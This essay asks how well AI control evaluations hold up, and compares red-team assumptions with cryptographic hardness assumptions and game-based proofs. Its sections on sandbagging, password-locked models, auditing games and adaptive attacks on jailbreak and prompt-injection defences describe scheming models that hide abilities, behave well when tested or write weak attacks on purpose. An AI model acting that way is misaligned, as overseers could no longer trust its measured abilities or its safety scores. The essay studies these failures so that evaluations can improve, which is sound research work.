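In a series of studies since 2024, researchers have examined whether evaluators can estimate a strategy's success rate when it succeeds so rarely that 30,000 runs would probably include no successes. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that n ordinary samples almost always contain no examples of an event much rarer than 1/n. The estimate is then zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

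Wu and Hilton tested alternatives on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or fragment of a word) as its next output. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

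One group of methods uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a failing input 1,000 times more likely, each appearance of that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other group fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to the rare event. The better method in this group splits each recorded internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different runs. With 65,000 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, but the calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

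Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling, like a red team, has to find inputs that trigger the failure, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give a cryptographic example in which another approach works better. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. An evaluator might similarly be able to estimate the chance of a catastrophic action without finding an input that causes it.

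Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs, and their results weaken the case for importance sampling. Its estimates for the rarest events were often zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves step by step towards internal states that produce the rare output, was closer to the true probabilities on average, but its estimates varied more.

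Which of those two methods did better depended on how errors were penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method won on two of the three models and tied on the third. The recombination method won when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. There is good reason to use the second scoring rule in a safety case, since an underestimate could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system.

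These studies estimate how often a random input causes a failure. The answer to a single input can vary too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, produced harmful content for 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. By sampling from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference, they matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may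 be a poor guide to the probability for another.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the failures of a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would respond with an unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous chemical information. A larger set of queries will usually include some with higher probabilities than any in the test. After a mathematical transformation, the highest probabilities tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

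Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries on several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Their method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that assumed a standard bell-shaped distribution did so in 72%. Their method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though they caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

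A forecast that is too low a third of the time, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, isn't a lower bound on safety. The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may break this assumption by adapting their queries to the model. A scheming model could also break it by behaving well whenever it thought it was being tested.

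For a control evaluation, these methods are therefore most useful once the red team has fixed a policy. They could use less computation to estimate how often that policy succeeds, but they could not show whether a more dangerous policy exists. Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious use. An evaluator could define an input distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every situation the model might meet in deployment, including those in which it would turn hostile. A method that could estimate extremely small probabilities might then detect the danger without anyone finding the triggering input.

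That is far beyond current methods, which have worked only for single tokens in tiny models. The closest progress is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the 2024 study. Their method starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and approximates how each layer of the network transforms it, without running any samples. In some tests it was over 100 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. However, the networks had random weights, and trained networks have far more structure that such an approximation could miss.

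### Can the score improve without the protocol getting safer?

Evaluators also use the safety score as a target. Redwood Research uses it both to estimate risk and to optimise safeguards, and its essay on controlling powerful AIs counts the ability to improve protocols by repeated testing as a major advantage of control. But people who optimise a measure often lose sight of what it was supposed to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of education, which people care about but measure by test scores.

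Suppose protocol A has a reported safety of 0.95 and a true worst-case safety of 0.60, because the red team missed its main weakness. Protocol B has a reported safety of 0.90 and a true worst-case safety of 0.85. A blue team that relies on the reported score will choose A. If it keeps revising its protocols against the same list of attacks, it will tend to find more protocols like A, which stop the listed attacks but few others.

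Researchers have had a similar argument about alignment auditing, which looks for hidden aims in AI models. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed judging auditing tools by how much they help AI auditors on a standard set of test models. Richard Ngo replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead researchers. Marks agreed but thought a carefully built metric could still help. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models might differ too much from the cases that concerned him most. His worry applies equally to control evaluations, which use harmless side tasks in place of real disasters.

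reinthal, a forum commenter who has worked as a red-teamer on a control project, argues that researchers should also measure other things, such as how long it takes to stop a misbehaving model. He also worries about attacks written by AI. A person who designs an attack can explain why it should work and then test the explanation, whereas an explanation for an AI's attack may be made up afterwards. If the AI that writes the attacks is itself scheming, it could deliberately write poor ones, and the protocol would get a high score it didn't deserve.

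Redwood Research replies that the worst-case assumption is harder to game by accident than any alternative Redwood knows of. A blue team can't raise its score by assuming that the model will be careless. The red team also studies each new protocol before attacking it, so a protocol that only blocks earlier attacks should fail against new ones.

How well this reply works depends on how much the red team misses. Suppose, ignoring sampling error, that every protocol's reported safety exceeds its true worst-case safety by at most 0.05. The blue team picks the protocol with the highest reported score, so the truly safest protocol can't score higher than the pick, and the pick can be at most 0.05 less safe. In the example with A and B, the gap for A was 0.35, and choosing by the score lowered true safety by 0.25. Optimising is therefore fairly harmless as long as the red team can find weaknesses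 as well as the blue team can hide them, but becomes dangerous if the blue team gets better at hiding them.

Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work* says that the two main purposes of control evaluations are to assess risk and to develop better safeguards. An evaluation can be less accurate and still serve the second purpose. If the red team overestimates the safety of every protocol by 0.20, the blue team can still rank them correctly, but a company that cites the best protocol's score in a safety case will badly understate the risk.

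Even with a perfect red team, the score would undervalue safeguards that work only against weaker schemers. Redwood Research suggests that researchers should spend most of their time on the worst case, then use their judgement to give those safeguards extra weight.

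## How can anyone tell whether the red team was strong enough?

A safety score from a control evaluation is a lower bound only if the red team attacks at least as well as the untrusted model could. If T is the set of strategies the red team tried and Π is the set open to the model, the assumption is

min over π in T of safety(P, π) ≤ min over π in Π of safety(P, π)

A control evaluation assumes that there is no attack the model could find and the red team missed. Nobody can prove this, just as nobody can prove the hardness assumption that has the same role in a cryptographic proof, such as the assumption that there is no fast way to factor large numbers.

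The red-team assumption is weaker than a hardness assumption in one respect, because a hardness assumption covers every feasible algorithm, while a red team only has to match one particular model. Suppose the best possible attack on a protocol would succeed 40% of the time, but the model could manage only 5%. A red team whose best attack succeeds 10% of the time is strong enough, and its report will overstate the danger. If next year's model could manage 20%, the same red team would be too weak.

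### Testing ability instead of motive

Redwood Research based control on ability because ability is much easier to measure than motive. A helpful model and one that skilfully pretends to be helpful give the same answers in a test. Ordinary training can't separate them either, because it rewards behaviour, which is the same in both.

If a task has a score, however, developers can train the model to do its best. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the score. A model that holds back scores worse, so training pushes it to stop holding back. Redwood Research concedes that machine learning isn't especially good at measuring ability, but thinks it is far worse at predicting which aims a model will end up with.

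This argument applies more directly to carrying out an attack than to inventing one. Training can show how well a model follows a plan the red team has written, but the model might have thought of a better plan. In a talk given when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading model, Redwood Research argued that the red team should still have the advantage because it has more time, probably knows the system in more detail, and can revise its plan after each failure. The model may have to succeed on its first attempt, because a company that catches it may stop using it.

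The speaker also suggested treating a model as untrusted once it can plan against safeguards about as well as a reasonably informed person with three minutes to think. A red team that works for weeks should easily outplan a model at that threshold, but the team's lead will shrink as models improve.

### Models with a password

A model might hide an ability even while developers train it to do its best. Researchers can study this risk by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and checking whether others can recover it, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

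1. They chose a strong model and a much weaker one. For programming problems these were a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters.
2. They trained the strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weak model otherwise.
3. They trained the locked model further, without using the password, and measured how much of its hidden ability came back.

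The password gave them the right answer to compare against, since they could use it to see how well the model could really perform.

The tests covered thousands of problems in programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each had its own password.

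Elicitation worked less well when the examples were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their true ability, and more examples of the same quality didn't bring them up to it.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to reward correct answers but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors, if the locked model already gave some correct answers. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct solutions to reward.

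Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a simple lock and that a model might hide an ability in more complicated ways. In a toy experiment, they found that models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. All the models were small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about which conditions help elicitation than about how well elicitation would work on a leading model today.

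### A contest with an answer key

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test as a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team of three or four people, the hiders, prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, or hiding their true ability in a test. Another team of the same size, the searchers, had to identify the sandbagging models. Part of a control red team's job is similar, because it also has to find out what a model can really do.

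The contest drew on Hofstätter and others' work on password-locked models, and on an auditing game by Marks and others in which teams searched for an objective deliberately trained into a model. Taylor and colleagues made the search harder by letting the hiders give honest models suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A referee enforced the rules. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points better on some task with its password than without it.

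In the first phase, the searchers had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three honest models and missing Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. They reported being confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

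In the second phase, the searchers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked answers. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, which they had identified correctly before. They finished with two correct out of five, slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each model.

The result is more encouraging for control than this score suggests. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It was less reliable for identifying them, because honest models sometimes improved too, but control evaluators don't need to know whether a model was sandbagging as long as they can measure its full performance.

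However, the single answer had to come from the task on which the model was sandbagging. Training on tasks where the model was already doing its best didn't work. This is a problem for control evaluations, because nobody can supply a correct example of an attack that no one has managed to carry out.

### Planting weaknesses for the red team to find

When a red team finds no successful attack, the protocol may be strong or the red team may be weak, and a reader can't determine which from the result alone. In a contest like Taylor and colleagues', someone already knows the correct answer, which exposes a weak search. Without that check, a developer would have received only a confident recommendation to deploy Cedar, backed by 160 hours of work.

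Evaluators could test a red team in a similar way by planting weaknesses in some practice protocols and counting how many it finds. If it found all 20 independently chosen weaknesses, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of weaknesses of that kind. To lower that limit to 1%, the team would have to find all of about 300 planted weaknesses. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and a single team of searchers, so they say they can't offer statistical guarantees.

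A red team may also pass because the planted weaknesses are too obvious. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier test models, including password-locked ones, whose hidden abilities were easy to elicit. Success on such a model shows that the model was weak, and is little evidence of how well the method would work on a more capable one. The paper describes training models to keep their knowledge hidden under both prompting and further training.

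Harder test models will help, but people can plant only the weaknesses they can think of. A red team might find all of those weaknesses and still miss an attack that only a model much better at planning than the test's designers would produce.

### Defences that worked until somebody attacked them harder

Researchers have broken many published defences for image classifiers, often with variants of simple attacks that were already known. A 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner is a well-known example.

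Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defences for language models. They tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used more computing power, and their attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence that had let through 2% of attacks on a standard test let through 96% of theirs. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) still describes this as the usual pattern.

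Many of the original tests used a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program that its users hadn't adjusted to the defence. The red team in a control evaluation avoids this mistake by studying the protocol before attacking it, but it can still stop too early. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a group of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours, even if an attack that uses less computing power fails.

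The 90% figure would be a poor estimate of how often a scheming model would succeed. Nasr and colleagues' attackers could try again and learn from each failure, whereas a deployed model might be caught after one bad attempt. Redwood Research argues from this difference that a red team can match the model. The red team gains this advantage only if it uses its extra attempts, so readers can learn little from a red team's failure unless they know how many times it tried and what it learned between attempts.

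Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can do no more than try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. Cryptographers are in the same position with hardness assumptions, but they have good reasons to trust some of these assumptions much more than others.

### What makes a hardness assumption credible?

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who shows her colleague Bob a new signature scheme. She says it is secure if a certain new problem is hard. Bob wonders whether her assumption is any weaker than "this signature scheme is secure". If it isn't, her proof is circular.

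Control evaluations have a similar problem. Suppose a red team's lowest score against protocol P is 0.95. Assuming that the model has no better attack on P is the same as assuming that P is at least 95% safe. By contrast, the assumption that factoring is hard isn't specific to any encryption scheme, so anyone who tries to factor large numbers tests it for every scheme that depends on it.

Naor proposes judging an assumption by how easily someone could show that it was false. Ideally, the designer of a scheme would publish a challenge that people could solve if the assumption were false, and anyone could check the solution. He sorts assumptions into three classes, though some fit none of them.

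| Class | How a referee checks a claimed refutation | Example of an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Quickly checks an answer to a short challenge | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | Checks an answer, but the challenge may be much longer | The problem behind RSA encryption is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | May have to run the challenger's program | A standard block cipher is secure |
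| None of these | May be unable to tell whether the challenger has won | Any program that produces a certain pair of numbers must "know" a related secret |

The first two classes differ in how fast the work of checking an assumption grows as the chance of a successful attack it allows, ε, gets smaller. The work grows with the logarithm of 1/ε in the first class and can grow with 1/ε in the second. If ε is one in a million, 1/ε is a million, but its base-2 logarithm is about 20.

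Even factoring needs a carefully designed challenge. A method that works on one number in 100,000 would expose a serious weakness, but it would almost certainly fail on a single number chosen at random. Naor's challenge therefore accepts the factors of any number in a large set that a short code can describe. Someone with the method can search the set for a number it works on, and the referee still checks only one answer. Organisers of a contest to attack a control protocol could similarly accept a successful attack on any of many tasks, since a protocol may be weak in only a few of them.

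The red-team assumption seems to belong in the third class. A challenger could submit a strategy, and a referee could run the protocol with the model following that strategy, then compare the success rate with the red team's best. Being in the third class wouldn't by itself make the assumption untrustworthy, because the ordinary assumption that AES is secure is in the same class. Naor admits that his classes leave out a major reason for accepting an assumption, the history of attempts to break it.

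For factoring, that history is public and easy to check. *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* in Scientific American reports that in September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number on social media and wrote "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges. Anyone could check the claim by dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number, without trusting Lu or knowing how he found it.

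*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the computing cost of that record at about $400,000. AI did much of the engineering, but the algorithm was the usual one for large numbers, and the cost fitted its known curve. Cryptographers can use the same curve to estimate the cost for larger numbers. The paper estimates $30 million for a 1,024-bit key and puts 2,048-bit keys, which are now common, roughly 100 billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

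If a red team breaks a simplified version of a control protocol in a week, nobody can calculate from this how long the full version would last, whereas cryptographers can estimate how hard a large number is to factor from the work needed to factor smaller ones. Developers also replace both the model and the safeguards, so a history of failed attacks on last year's system may not carry over. And if the protocol is private, only people chosen by the developer can attack it, and they may have little to gain from embarrassing the developer. Anyone can try to factor public challenge numbers, and those who succeed become famous.

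Naor ends his list of open problems by asking for falsifiable assumptions about what human users can do, because people are often the weakest part of a secure system. Evaluators could apply the same idea to red teams, making a testable claim about teams in general rather than the more circular assumption that one team found the worst attack on one protocol. They might claim, for example, that four experienced people with 160 hours and full documentation will find at least 90% of the weaknesses in a published collection of test protocols. Outsiders could test this claim repeatedly with different teams, and the results would be relevant to every evaluation that used a similar team. Evaluators would still not know whether the weaknesses in the collection resembled those in the real protocol.

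### Hardness assumptions can weaken too

Expert scrutiny doesn't guarantee that an assumption will hold. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK had reached the third round of a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with the AI model Mythos Preview, had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size.

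According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model, working largely on its own, found the weakness in about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

In December, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a joint statement by US cybersecurity officials that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that AI labs had confirmed key encryption flaws and were working with the US government to address them.

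The security game itself still applies as AI improves. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that the standard security definitions already cover AI attackers, because they cover every efficient attacker. But particular hardness assumptions may become less believable as AI gets better at finding attacks. The definition of worst-case safety will likewise apply equally well to stronger models, but a claim that a given red team can match the current model will not carry over to them.

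Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that breaking one cryptographic assumption or system can reduce trust in any other. Similarly, if a model defeated a protocol that an experienced red team had failed to break, companies that had used similar teams would have reason to doubt their own scores. But the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that in the best case AI codebreaking will give people real confidence in the problems that survive it. A control protocol would also gain credibility if it survived a stronger attacker than the model it was built to contain.

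### When the model is better than its red team

The assumption is most likely to fail when the model can plan better than the people who are supposed to imitate it. The experiment with Llama 7B is a small version of this situation, because the teacher was weaker than the model it taught. Elicitation recovered some of the model's hidden ability but often left much of it hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their methods may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples.

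AI could take over some of the red team's work. When Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on a selection of defences, the people succeeded in every case and the search in 69%. The human result counts the combined success of more than 500 participants, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical human red team would beat the search. The comparison also dates from 2025, and the attack on HAWK shows that AI can now find weaknesses that experts have missed, at least in mathematics, where a proposed attack is easy to check.

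The untrusted model itself is the most natural choice for an AI red team, since nothing else is sure to match its ability. But a scheming model would have a reason to write weak attacks, so evaluators would need to train it to attack as well as it can. They could do this without human examples, by using reinforcement learning to reward the attacks that the control evaluation records as successful.

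This training has the same problem that Greenblatt and colleagues encountered in mathematics. If the protocol is strong, almost no attacks succeed, so there is almost nothing to reward. Evaluators would see the same failures whether the model couldn't defeat the protocol or wasn't trying.

One remedy might be to start with a protocol weak enough that some attacks succeed, then gradually strengthen it. That should help if the model holds back against every version, but a more careful schemer could try its hardest against the weak versions and hold back only against the one the company plans to deploy. Taylor and colleagues' results are discouraging because training a model on tasks where it was already doing its best failed to restore its performance on the task where it was sandbagging.

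A weaker AI that the developer trusts would have no hidden motive to fail, but it might not be good enough at finding weaknesses. Evaluators could plant weaknesses to test either this AI or a stronger one that the developer doesn't trust. If the AI missed planted weaknesses that people found, the evaluators would know not to rely on it, whether it was incapable or unwilling. A good result would be harder to interpret, because a scheming model that recognised which weaknesses were planted could report those and keep quiet about others.

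Redwood Research doesn't expect control to work indefinitely. The speaker in its talk thought control could substantially reduce the risk from models that can replace top human experts, but guessed it would be useless against sufficiently powerful AI.

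## How do cryptographers check security proofs, and when does the checking fail?

A referee who accepts a hardness assumption still has to check that the security claim follows from it. In a cryptographic proof, the referee examines the definition of security, the assumption, a chain of games connecting the two, and a final bound on the adversary's advantage. Each step from one game to the next is called a game hop, and a referee can usually check one hop without keeping the rest of the proof in mind.

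### A proof in five hops

Dziembowski and colleagues give a short example that relates two definitions of secure encryption. In IND-CPA, the adversary submits pairs of messages, m₀ and m₁, and tries to tell Left, which encrypts m₀, from Right, which encrypts m₁. In real-or-random security, the adversary submits one message at a time and tries to tell Real, which encrypts the message, from Random, which returns a random string as long as the ciphertext would be.

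Real-or-random security provably implies IND-CPA security. If no feasible adversary can tell Real from Random with an advantage above ε, then none has an advantage above 2ε in the IND-CPA game.

The proof uses two go-betweens, First and Second. Each accepts a pair of messages, sends one to Real or Random, and returns the reply. First sends m₀, and Second sends m₁.

| Game | What the adversary is talking to | Change from the previous game |
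|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | |
| 1 | First, connected to Real | None |
| 2 | First, connected to Random | At most ε |
| 3 | Second, connected to Random | None |
| 4 | Second, connected to Real | At most ε |
| 5 | Right | None |

The hop from game 0 to game 1 is exact because First and Real together draw one key and then encrypt m₀ from every pair, as Left does. No adversary could notice the change, even with unlimited computing power.

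The next hop uses the assumption. Suppose an adversary A outputs 1 with probability 0.30 in game 1 and 0.42 in game 2. Together, A and First form a single program, B, which sends single messages and reads the replies, so it can play the real-or-random game. A is in game 1 when B faces Real and in game 2 when B faces Random. B therefore distinguishes Real from Random with an advantage of 0.12, and the assumption limits that advantage to ε.

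The hop from game 2 to game 3 is also exact, because Random uses only the length of the message, and both messages have the same length. If the definition allowed messages of different lengths, an adversary could detect the switch from the length of the reply, and the proof would fail at this step.

The last two hops are the first two in reverse, with Second in place of First. Write p₀ to p₅ for the probability that A outputs 1 in each game. The exact hops contribute nothing to the total, so

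p₅ − p₀ = (p₂ − p₁) + (p₄ − p₃) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε

If the six probabilities were 0.30, 0.30, 0.42, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.50, A's advantage would be 0.20, with 0.12 from the first use of the assumption and 0.08 from the second. B does hardly any more work than A, because it makes the same number of queries and only has to drop one message from each pair.

The theorem works in only one direction. A scheme that adds a 0 to the end of every ciphertext can still be IND-CPA secure, but an adversary can easily tell its ciphertexts from random strings. Dziembowski and colleagues mention that the two definitions become equivalent if Random encrypts a string of zeros instead. Cryptographers have made comparisons like this since at least 1997, when Bellare, Desai and colleagues defined several notions of secure encryption in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* and calculated how much security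 each reduction between them loses.

### Games that differ only in rare cases

Many proofs also need a hop between two games that behave identically unless something unlikely happens. Bellare and Rogaway, in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, write each game as a program containing a flag called *bad*. The flag starts as false, and once it becomes true it stays true. Two games are "identical until bad" if their code differs only in what happens after the program sets the flag. The fundamental lemma of game playing says that for two such games, G and H,

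|Pr[A outputs 1 in G] − Pr[A outputs 1 in H]| ≤ Pr[A's run sets *bad*]

Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, calls his version of this fact "completely trivial" and proves it in three lines. In runs that never set the flag, A sees the same replies in both games and gives the same output, so these runs contribute equally to both probabilities. Any difference must come from the other runs, whose total probability is Pr[*bad*].

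One use of the lemma fills a gap in the earlier account of counter mode, where the bound compared a block cipher with a random function. Under a given key, a block cipher never turns two different blocks into the same output, whereas a random function chooses each output independently and so sometimes repeats one. The ideal version of a block cipher is therefore a random permutation, which is random except that different blocks always get different outputs. The switching lemma bounds how well an adversary can tell a random permutation from a random function.

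To prove it, we write both games so that they answer each new query by drawing a random block. If that block has already appeared as an answer, both games set *bad*. The function game then returns the repeated block, while the permutation game draws again from the unused blocks. Their code is otherwise the same, so the fundamental lemma applies, and we only need to calculate the probability of a repeat.

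By the time of the *i*-th query, at most *i* − 1 blocks have appeared. If there are N possible blocks, the chance of drawing one of these is at most (*i* − 1)/N. Adding this up over q queries gives

(0 + 1 + … + (q − 1))/N = q(q − 1)/2N

With 128-bit blocks, N is 2¹²⁸. An adversary that sees q = 2³² blocks, or about 69 gigabytes, gains an advantage of at most about 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁶⁵, roughly 3 in 10²⁰. *PRP/PRF Switching Lemma* uses this as the second of two steps. The first step replaces AES with a random permutation, which adds whatever advantage the assumption about AES allows to the bound. The second replaces the permutation with a random function, which adds q(q − 1)/2N.

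Some older ciphers use 64-bit blocks, and for them the same 2³² queries make the bound about ½, which is almost no guarantee. In 2016 cryptographers demonstrated practical attacks on internet connections that still used these ciphers.

### Why cryptographers began writing proofs this way

Bellare and Rogaway released the first version of their paper on 30 November 2004, and Shoup released his on the same day. Shoup had worked independently of them, though all three had used games in earlier proofs.

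Shoup wanted to control the complexity of proofs that might otherwise be so messy and subtle that hardly anyone could verify them. In an older style of proof, a referee had to examine one large program that simulated the adversary's whole environment while also trying to solve the hard problem. Shoup recommends breaking the argument into steps, or hops, of three types. A hop can be exact, use an assumption that two things are hard to tell apart, or depend on an unlikely event. He adds that the technique only organises a proof, and that the ideas must come from elsewhere.

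Bellare and Rogaway are stricter about form than Shoup, who treats games as probability spaces and reasons about them in ordinary mathematical language. They treat games as code, so a referee can check some hops by comparing two programs line by line. They said the field needed this because, in their opinion, many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and cryptography might be approaching "a crisis of rigor".

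Shai Halevi, another cryptographer, then argued for software that would help people write and check such proofs. Bellare and Rogaway agreed, and said the possibility of such tools was one reason they wrote games as code. Halevi also thought the trouble was partly social, since cryptographers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals.

Bellare and Rogaway, who invented the new style, made errors using it themselves. Their paper's main result concerns triple encryption, which runs a block cipher three times with independent keys. The paper argues that with the key and block sizes of DES, an old US standard, an adversary's advantage stays small until it has made about 2⁷⁸ queries. In 2009 Gaži and Maurer found errors in the proof, repaired it, and recovered the result up to a constant factor.

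### What proof checkers add

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. EasyCrypt is one designed for game-based cryptography. Its users write games as small programs that make random choices, then justify each hop between games, while automatic solvers handle much of the routine logic. According to Barthe, one of its developers, people have used EasyCrypt to verify electronic voting protocols and a key protocol of Amazon's cloud key-management service.

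CryptoVerif can search for the sequence of games automatically. Blanchet and Pointcheval presented the method in *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games* as the first automatic technique for proving both protocols and their building blocks secure against adversaries with limited computing power. In *Mechanizing Game-Based Proofs of Security Protocols*, Blanchet describes the tool's output as a sequence of games, so a person can read it.

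Computer-generated proofs can be weaker than they look. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) compared one from this early work with the original human proof for the same signature scheme. They found that the computer-generated proof never simulated the interaction with the adversary, so in their view it wasn't a reduction. They also counted 14,800 lines of code in the prover, all of which a sceptical referee would have to trust.

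Hopscotch, the framework that Dziembowski and colleagues published in 2026, works inside Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant. Lean's small core program checks every step, so a mistake in Hopscotch's automation can't make Lean accept a false step. For the five-hop proof, the user lists the six games, and Hopscotch justifies all five hops without further help.

To prove that a hop is exact, the user can supply a function that translates one system's internal state into the other's. Lean then checks that the starting states correspond and that every query preserves the correspondence. Suppose one system keeps one list of the messages it has seen and the other keeps two copies. The function duplicates the list, and the proof shows that the two copies stay the same.

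Hopscotch guesses only simple functions of this kind. In a longer proof about combining encryption with a tamper check, it handled three of the seven hops automatically, and the user had to supply a function for each of the other four.

Once Lean accepts a chain, a general theorem converts it into a bound. For every adversary against the scheme, the theorem constructs an adversary against each assumption, then multiplies that adversary's advantage by the number of times the proof uses the assumption. The five-hop proof uses real-or-random security once in each direction, so the bound is again 2ε. A referee can read the count from the finished proof without trusting whoever added up the losses.

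The referee also doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Dziembowski and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to help with small lemmas, and gave a more general theorem to an AI system called Aristotle, which produced the proof and several intermediate definitions. Lean checked these steps the same way it checked the ones people wrote.

Hopscotch doesn't check how long a reduction takes to run. Suppose a scheme sends every message unencrypted, so an adversary A has an advantage of 1. A purported reduction to the security of AES could use a solver B that ignores A and tries all 2¹²⁸ keys, which lets B tell AES from a random function almost perfectly. A's advantage is then at most B's advantage plus a tiny error, but this inequality is useless because AES is assumed to be secure only against fast programs, and B is far too slow.

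Readers of a Hopscotch proof have to rule this out themselves. For a claim about growing key lengths, Dziembowski and colleagues require that the proof's nesting depth stay below a fixed limit and that every reduction run in polynomial time. They say most other tools don't check running times either, though Barthe describes some support for reasoning about running times in EasyCrypt and an earlier system, CertiCrypt.

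A proof checker also can't check whether the definition describes the real system. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, has an option that lets two computers start a connection from a key they already share. Researchers had studied this option in two automated analyses, one of them using CryptoVerif, and in a set of handwritten proofs. In 2019, Drucker and Gueron found an attack on it that misleads a computer about whom it is talking to. They warned that automatic proofs may be wrong or incomplete if the underlying model leaves out an assumption.

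### A gap that lasted seven years

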